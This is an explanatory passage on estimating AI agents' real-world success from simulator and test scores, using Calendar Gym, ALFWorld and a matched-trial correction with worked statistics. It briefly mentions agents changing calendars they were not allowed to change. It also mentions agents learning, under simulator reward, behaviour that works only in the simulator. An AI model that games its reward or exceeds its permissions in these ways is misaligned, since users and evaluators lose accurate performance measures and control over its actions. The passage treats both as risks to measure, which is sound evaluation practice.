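Software agents don't have to deal with grip or friction, and a test copy of a program can behave exactly like the one people use. But their success rate can still fall by more than half when a task is worded as an ordinary request instead of a precise specification. Calendar Gym, which the company Turing built, tests whether an agent can schedule meetings when it can see only part of other people's calendars. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that success on this test dropped from roughly 90% with exact identifiers to roughly 40% with ordinary descriptions.

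Both versions required the same actions, so the 50-point difference comes from having to work out what the words refer to. A request to "move the design review to the team calendar" might match three calendars, only one of which the agent is allowed to change. The easier test left less for the agent to work out, as BUTLER's template instructions did.

Even the 40% comes from a test environment, which can be reset after a mistake. Real colleagues reply late, change their minds and use nicknames, and a wrong guess can send an invitation to 30 people before anyone notices. If an agent will receive requests in plain language, its developers should use the score from the plain-language version of the test and separately count the attempts that changed the wrong calendar.

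Software makes real-world success easier to record. After an agent schedules a meeting, a program can check whether the meeting exists, who was invited and whether anyone corrected it within a day. These checks don't prove that it was the meeting the user wanted, so a sample of users still has to confirm the results.

### Estimating real performance from a simulator score

Estimating real-world performance from a simulator score starts with listing everything the simulator gives the agent that the real setting won't. For ALFWorld, this includes the list of admissible actions, exact object names, reliable messages after each command and physical actions that never fail. Removing these one at a time, as in the BUTLER experiment, shows which of them the score depends on. Such tests are often easy to run in simulation, and a large drop in the score can make a hardware trial unnecessary.

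The testers next run matched trials. They choose starting situations at random from those the agent will meet in use, set each one up both in the simulator and in reality, and apply the same time limit and definition of success. If they want to choose between policies, they should test several of different quality. If the simulator ranks these accurately, the testers can then use it to narrow a long list to two or three for more real trials.

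If the aim is a success rate for one policy, the matched trials can correct the simulator score. Suppose 50 matched starts give these results:

| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the simulator | 28 | 10 |
| Fails in the simulator | 2 | 10 |

The policy succeeds in 76% of these starts in the simulator and 60% in reality. If it also succeeds in 80% of 1,000 other simulated starts of the same kind, the corrected estimate is

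$$\hat{R} = \bar{S} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - S_i) = 0.80 - 0.16 = 0.64,$$

where $R_i$ and $S_i$ are now 1 or 0 for a single start. The 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - b^2}{n} + \frac{\bar{S}(1-\bar{S})}{N}},$$

where $d$ is the share of matched starts with different outcomes (here 0.24), $b$ is the average difference (−0.16), $n$ is 50 and $N$ is 1,000. This gives a margin of 13 points. The 50 real trials alone would give 60% with a margin of 14 points, so the 1,000 simulated episodes have added almost nothing.

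The simulator runs would add more if the simulator failed on the same starts as the real system. If the policy never succeeded in reality after failing in the simulator, and its overall success rates were still 76% in the simulator and 60% in reality, the margin would shrink to about 10 points. Simulator and real success rates can correlate highly across policies without the outcomes matching on individual starts, so the testers have to check for that match in their own table.

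The correction applies only to the policy and conditions in the matched trials. DREAM's results show that the bias can differ between policies, and further training on the simulator's reward can increase the bias if the agent learns behavior that works only in the simulator. A new version of the policy therefore needs new matched trials, even if its simulator score is higher.

Harmful outcomes need to be counted separately in real trials, because simulated violations predicted real ones poorly in the ManiGuard experiments. Even if 60 supervised attempts produce no serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, which for a robot that does ten chores a day would mean a serious accident every two days on average.
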